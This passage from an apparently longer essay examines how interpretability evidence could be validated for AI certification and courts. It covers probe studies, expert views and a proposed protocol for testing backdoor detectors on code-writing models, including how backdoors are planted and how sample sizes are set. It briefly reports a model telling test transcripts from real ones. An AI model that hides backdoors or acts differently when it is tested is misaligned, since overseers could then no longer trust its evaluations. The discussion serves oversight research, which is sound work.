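The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote. The last two methods are nearly the same, since both push Qwen's activations towards their average across the hazards it had detected. The table shows each method at its strongest setting. At a weaker setting, each lost as many correct detections as it gained.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model's internal knowledge is almost perfect but that current methods can't reliably turn it into correct answers. They want regulators to ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people find and correct errors. That request is sensible, but several features of the study weaken the conclusion about Qwen.

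The researchers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" to decide whether Qwen had detected a hazard. The search missed similar wording that Qwen often used, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were apparently not missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their estimates, because they used the same search before and after each intervention, but the interventions couldn't correct errors that Qwen hadn't made.

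The claim of near-perfect knowledge may also be overstated. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in cases the physician wrote, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was written by the physician or was a real message would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probes did much better, but part of their success may reflect the difference in writing style. They also reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Much of what they detected may therefore have been present in the words of the message, just as word embeddings already contained much of the geography. Basu and colleagues did not compare the probes with probes on a randomised copy of Qwen, which would have helped to test this.

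The comparison of interventions also counts only the hazardous cases. A method that made Qwen recommend an ambulance for everybody would correct every missed hazard and lose no correct detections. A hospital would therefore need to see the effect on harmless cases before using any of these methods.

The sparse autoencoder result is the most useful for a court. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features significantly associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 changed none of Qwen's classified answers. Their autoencoder was weak, trained on only about 63,000 tokens and with about 1,455 features active at a time, and other layers may have compensated for the change. Even so, an expert who had seen only the associations might have told a court that these features drove Qwen's decisions, a claim the intervention did not support.

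### What certification experts think

Certifiers have to decide how much weight such evidence deserves before a product goes on sale. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland between January and March 2024. All 15 knew about both AI explanation methods and certification. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, so the interviews are useful for identifying arguments but can't establish how common each view is.

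The experts broadly split into two groups. Some expected explanation methods to matter little in certification, because certifiers can set thresholds for a system's performance and because explanations of complex systems are not reliable or complete enough. Others had used the methods to find biases and errors during development. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds some of them should be used alongside testing, formal verification and human inspectors. Even this group regarded explanations as only a small part of the evidence.

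The two camps disagree less than it seems, because a method could be good enough for finding faults but not for ruling them out. A developer who follows a false lead from SHAP loses a few hours, while a certifier who relies on SHAP to conclude that a system has no serious bias may approve a dangerous product.

Almost all the experts doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, or thought that it would at least require user studies. This may be true of explainability in general, which includes whether people understand an explanation, but it is too pessimistic about individual claims. Researchers can measure whether renaming two parameters stops an error, and what share of such claims a method gets wrong.

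Two of the experts raised a more practical problem. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and assume that the evidence is correct. With explanation methods, a manufacturer could submit false evidence in good faith because nobody noticed that the software's explanation was wrong. Fresz and colleagues point out that either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which they can hardly do at present, or certifiers would have to examine how the explanations were produced. To do that, certifiers would need expertise in these methods, and one of the experts doubted that even members of standards committees have time to keep up with the field.

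## What a validation fit for certification would require

No published standard exists yet for certifiers who have no time to follow interpretability research, but four proposals from 2026 each supply part of one.

### Four proposals

Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to write auditing guidelines together, as biologists did when they agreed on what to report about gene-activity experiments. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, and use them to draft guidelines that anyone could challenge. Under the sample guidelines, auditors would run a method on random networks, retrain sparse autoencoders with different random seeds, and accept a method only after it recovered the mechanism of a compiled network.

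Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary audit. A hospital's model reads short descriptions of patients and flags likely heart attacks, and researchers say they have found the responsible components by activation patching. The auditors check the prompts and reproduce the main results, then notice that the researchers measured only whether a patch made the answer "urgent" more probable. Suppose a patch raises "urgent" from 30% to 40% and "not urgent" from 30% to 45%, while other words fall from 40% to 15%. "Urgent" has become more probable, but "not urgent" is now the more likely answer. When the auditors compare the two labels directly, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the study until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

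An audit like this can catch a bad measure, but it doesn't show how often studies that pass are wrong. Lan and colleagues accept that passing doesn't make a study sound. They also built a simple checker that uses a language model to look for seven kinds of evidence, such as causal tests, in a written explanation. The checker uses only the text, so an explanation could still pass if the researcher misreported a test.

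Lee and colleagues set three standards for interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds on new kinds of input as well as on repeat runs) and predictive (it can be used to forecast failures that nobody has seen yet). In one of their examples, a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat conversations, failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two, while attention maps, which show how heavily a model weighs each word, fail all three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and showing that a claim is falsifiable does not show that it is true.

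*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) is about using AI systems to make claims about people, but much of its reasoning also applies to claims about models. In its main example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and rejects low-scoring applicants for lacking diligence. The model's accuracy supports the forecast, but not the judgement of character or the belief that rejecting these people improves recruitment. Similarly, a high score from a deception probe, the conclusion that the model lied and the decision to withdraw it each need their own evidence.

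Mukundan and colleagues would require the institution to write a "Validity Case". It would state the claim behind a decision, what the measurements mean, what could undermine the inference, and why the evidence applies in this setting. It would also state how much reliance the evidence justifies, who must answer a challenge, and when to stop relying on the evidence. An assessor would then reach one of four findings. The table adds an interpretability example to each.

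| Finding | Response | Interpretability example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "This circuit explains the refusal", with no cut-off |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it | A deception probe tested only on instructed lies |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it | A backdoor detector tested on variants of one model |
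| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | A deception probe that turns out to respond to double negatives |

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, would judge the arrangements around a system. Their measure, Verification Coverage, checks whether a particular use of the system has a defined domain, a way to check outputs, monitoring after release, a responsible organisation, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. Each of the six scores 1 or 0, and the lowest is the overall score, so a system with no route of appeal is not authorised, however good the interpretability evidence is.

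This rule is strict. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of the device's performance after release. Most of the others would presumably have failed it. They also note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has withdrawn its 2022 circular, the official text that came closest to requiring a validated explanation. Regulation B itself still applies.

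None of the four proposals sets a maximum error rate or a number of test cases. Mukundan and colleagues rightly argue that no single accuracy threshold could suit every use, because the harm from an error varies. A regulator would still have to choose a threshold for each use.

### An illustrative protocol

Suppose a regulator wants to certify a tool that detects backdoors in models that write code. The following design is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it.

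The regulator first specifies the claim to be validated. In this case, the claim is that the tool detects whether some short phrase makes a model write insecure code in at least half of its answers, when the model otherwise rarely does so. The claim covers fine-tuned versions of named open models, and its context of use is a developer's decision whether to investigate a model before release. It doesn't cover how the backdoor works, which would need different evidence. For example, according to *Position*, changing behaviour by steering a sparse autoencoder feature shows that the feature matters, but not that it represents a single concept.

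An independent body then builds the faulty models. It plants backdoors by several methods, such as training on example conversations, training on fictional documents and reinforcement learning, because AuditBench's results depended heavily on how researchers had planted each behaviour. Some triggers should work only half the time. At least one planting method should be new to the tool's developer, to test whether the tool works on faults it wasn't designed for. The body confirms each backdoor by entering its trigger phrase.

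The clean models get as much retraining as the faulty ones, but on harmless material. Some should resemble the faulty models. For example, one might switch to French when it sees a certain phrase, and another might write insecure code at a steady low rate with no trigger. A "clean" model might also have a natural backdoor, as some did in TrojAI, so the body decides in advance that if an analyst flags a clean model and supplies a phrase that triggers the backdoor, the flag counts as correct.

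The independent body keeps the test models on its own computers, as NIST did for TrojAI, and gives the developer a separate set for practice. It should also limit the number of attempts. If a barely inadequate tool has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits ten such versions, each tested on new models, has a 40% chance that at least one passes.

Two analysts from different organisations would examine each model without knowing how many models are faulty or what the other analyst concluded. Barez and colleagues recommend similar blinding for explanations that software generates automatically. They propose that human experts check a random sample, perhaps 5%, without knowing which explanations the software had flagged as doubtful. Every automated finding would come with an estimated error rate, and regulators would treat it as a hypothesis until it passed a human or causal check.

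The body scores the final verdict, not each stage of the analysis, so it does not have to guess how often errors at different stages coincide. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) gives a formula for combining the error rates of a multi-stage information system when the errors are independent. If three stages (a sparse autoencoder, a model that labels its features, and an analyst) each introduced an error in 5% of cases, independent errors would affect about 14% of cases. If the errors tended to coincide, the figure could be as low as 5%.

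Before testing starts, the body writes down the score at which the tool flags a model, how to combine the two analysts' verdicts, the pass marks, when testing will stop and how to treat inconclusive answers. For a tool meant to catch backdoors, it makes sense to count "inconclusive" on a faulty model as a miss, since the developer would have received no warning. On clean models, the body reports inconclusive answers separately and leaves them out of the false positive rate, so an analyst who avoids difficult cases has fewer cases to support a low rate.

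The certificate would lapse after certain changes, which the certifying body would specify in advance, such as a new base model, a new training method, a new version of the tool or a different AI agent running it. For small changes, the body could accept a shorter test with a looser pass mark until the full test is complete.

### How many models the test needs

Suppose the regulator requires a false positive rate below 1%. By the same calculation as for fingerprint examiners, showing this with 95% confidence requires testing the tool on 299 independent clean models with no false alarms, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. A hundred clean models would not be enough, because a tool with a false positive rate of 1% would produce no false alarms on them 37% of the time.

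The same calculation works for missed faults. The table gives the number of independent cases needed for 95% confidence.

| To show an error rate below | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If a tool detects 14 faults out of 14, the result supports a sensitivity of at least about 81% with 95% confidence, not the 100% its developer might claim, since 0.05^(1/14) is about 0.81. To support at least 90%, the tool would have to detect 29 faults out of 29, or 45 out of 46.

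Inconclusive answers weaken the result. If the analysts reached no conclusion on 100 of the 299 clean models and raised no false alarms on the rest, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 1.5% instead of 1%, and the tool would fail.

A good tool can easily fail a test this small. A tool whose actual false positive rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would have only a 22% chance of testing 299 clean models without a false alarm. Its developer would do better to run a larger test that allows a few errors.

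The test's size has to be fixed in advance, though. Suppose the tool raises one false alarm in 299 models, and the testers add 174 more because one error in 473 would also be acceptable. After another false alarm, they add 155 more. Each check looks reasonable alone, but together they give a tool with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1% a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that interpretability researchers often adjust their tests as they watch the results. The paper offers confidence bounds and stopping rules that remain valid under such adjustments, so a regulator could permit a flexible test if it required such a method from the start.

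### Why variants of one model are not independent cases

All of these numbers hold only if, given the tool's overall error rate, its results on different models are independent. But models retrained from the same base share most of their internal structure, so a harmless feature of the base that sets off the tool will probably do so in many of the variants. If the feature doesn't set off the tool, the variants may all pass for the same reason.

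Suppose the 299 clean models are 23 variants of each of 13 base models. If variants of the same base always got the same verdict, there would be only 13 independent cases, and finding no false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 21%. The verdicts are probably less strongly correlated than that. Survey statisticians describe such clustering with a correlation ρ, and divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster. If ρ is 0.1, the 299 models are equivalent to about 93 independent ones, and the upper bound on the false positive rate is roughly 3%.

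The same applies to faults. AuditBench's 56 models share one base model and have only 14 behaviours among them, and auditing each model repeatedly adds no new behaviours.

A regulator can partly avoid the problem by narrowing the claim. If the certificate covers only fine-tuned versions of one named model, the test models can share that base, because every model the certificate covers shares it too. The test models must still differ in their training data and methods about as much as the versions that developers will submit. A claim about code-writing models in general would need many unrelated base models, and 299 suitable ones may not exist.

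### Objections to certifying explanations

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that regulators should care more about whether an AI system's outputs are reliable than whether anyone can explain them. A well-tested diagnostic tool can help patients even if nobody knows how it works, and a misleading explanation can lead a doctor to trust bad advice. Konrad and colleagues compare AI systems to surgeons, whom hospitals authorise based on exams, supervised practice and results, without any theory of how a surgeon's brain works.

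Konrad and colleagues rely on a "53-point gap" as evidence that understanding a model doesn't give control over it. Basu and colleagues found this gap between what their medical model represented and what it did. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to be the difference between two unlike measures: the probes' AUROC (98.2%) and the share of hazards that the model's answers caught (45%, an underestimate).

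Their main argument still holds for many decisions. A bank supervisor who wants to know whether a model predicts defaults should compare its predictions with what borrowers did. But outcomes can't show why the model refused an applicant, who may be legally entitled to the reason. Mukundan and colleagues describe a similar problem in epidemiology, where the same case count can reflect different numbers of infections and different detection rates. For example, a count of 100 could mean that doctors detected a tenth of 1,000 infections or half of 200, and counting the detected cases more accurately wouldn't show which.

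Outcome testing also covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They accept that inspecting a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, but deny that such inspection should determine whether anyone may use the model. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel say that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. Neither paper gives a reason to exempt interpretability tools from testing. The protocol above tests their outcomes too, by measuring whether they correctly flag backdoors.

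Rudin (2018) objects more fundamentally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that institutions shouldn't explain black boxes when they could use models simple enough to understand directly. She reasons that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the person reading it can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

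Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race, apart from race's correlation with age and criminal history. A rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people entered 1% of those inputs incorrectly, more than half of all defendants would have at least one wrong entry.

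Rudin's case is strong for credit, bail and other decisions based on tables of meaningful data, where she finds that simple models often perform as well as complex ones. A regulator could reasonably ask a lender to show why a simple model would not be adequate before accepting any SHAP plot. The case is much weaker for large language models, since nobody has built a model of comparable ability that people can read like a short list of rules. Designing a model around labelled concepts doesn't remove the need for testing. Basu and colleagues found that adjusting random concepts in Steerling corrected more errors than adjusting the relevant ones.

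The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations of a whole model. A claim about a single decision, such as "the bank would have approved her if she had lived in the neighbouring postcode", can be completely true without reproducing the rest of the model.

Failing to find a fault doesn't prove there is none. Interpretability tools capture only part of what a model computes, and a dangerous mechanism could be in the part they miss. It is unclear whether an auditor would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% before ruling out deception, and no current method comes near the higher figure.

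No certificate can establish that a model has no hidden dangers, but a clean result is still evidence. A tool with a sensitivity of 81% and a false positive rate of 1% gives a clean result for 19% of faulty models and 99% of fault-free ones, so a clean result cuts the odds of a fault to about a fifth. That holds only for faults like those in the test set. The sensitivity could be zero for a kind of fault that nobody has tested, so the certificate has to name the kind of fault it covers.

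A provider could also tune a model until it passes, so the independent body should keep the details of its tests confidential and renew them regularly.

Some researchers think it is too early for standards because the methods change so quickly, but Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as activation patching will outlast particular tools. A test that counts right and wrong verdicts depends even less on the technique, so a regulator could apply it to methods that don't exist yet.

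### How much depends on the tool

The error rate that a regulator or court should accept depends on what else supports the decision and which mistake would do more harm.

In a single trial, the judge decides only whether the jury may hear the evidence. The other side can challenge it, and there is usually other evidence. Suppose an expert plants 14 different backdoors in copies of the disputed model, makes 59 clean copies, and the method classifies every copy correctly. These results support a sensitivity of at least 81% and a false positive rate below 5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. If the other evidence already made a backdoor as likely as not, the method flagging the disputed model would raise the probability to about 94%. If the probability was 1 in 20 before the flag, it would rise only to about 46%. Evidence of this strength could reasonably be admissible, as long as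 the jury heard both error rates and the expert did not present the flag as proof.

In a filing, such as technical documentation under the EU AI Act or a developer's safety case, there may be no one to cross-examine the expert, and the bigger danger is false reassurance. Suppose behavioural tests have left a 2% chance that a model has the fault. A clean result from a tool with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would reduce this to about 0.4%, but if the tool's sensitivity were 20%, the chance would fall only to about 1.6%. Both calculations assume that the tool doesn't tend to miss the same faults as the behavioural tests. The regulator therefore needs to know the tool's sensitivity more than its false positive rate. It should also ask whether another analyst reached the same result, since, as Mahale puts it, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion."

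A tool must meet a far higher standard if it is the sole ground for certification, because no other check would catch the faults it misses. Suppose 1 model in 20 has the fault, and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. About 1 in 190 of the models it passes would be faulty. That might be tolerable for a minor defect that developers can fix after release. If the fault could cause a catastrophe and the regulator would accept only 1 faulty model in 10,000 certified, the sensitivity would have to exceed 99.8%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require the tool to detect about 1,600 independent faults without missing one. Even then, Konrad and colleagues would refuse authorisation unless the system also had monitoring, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawing it.
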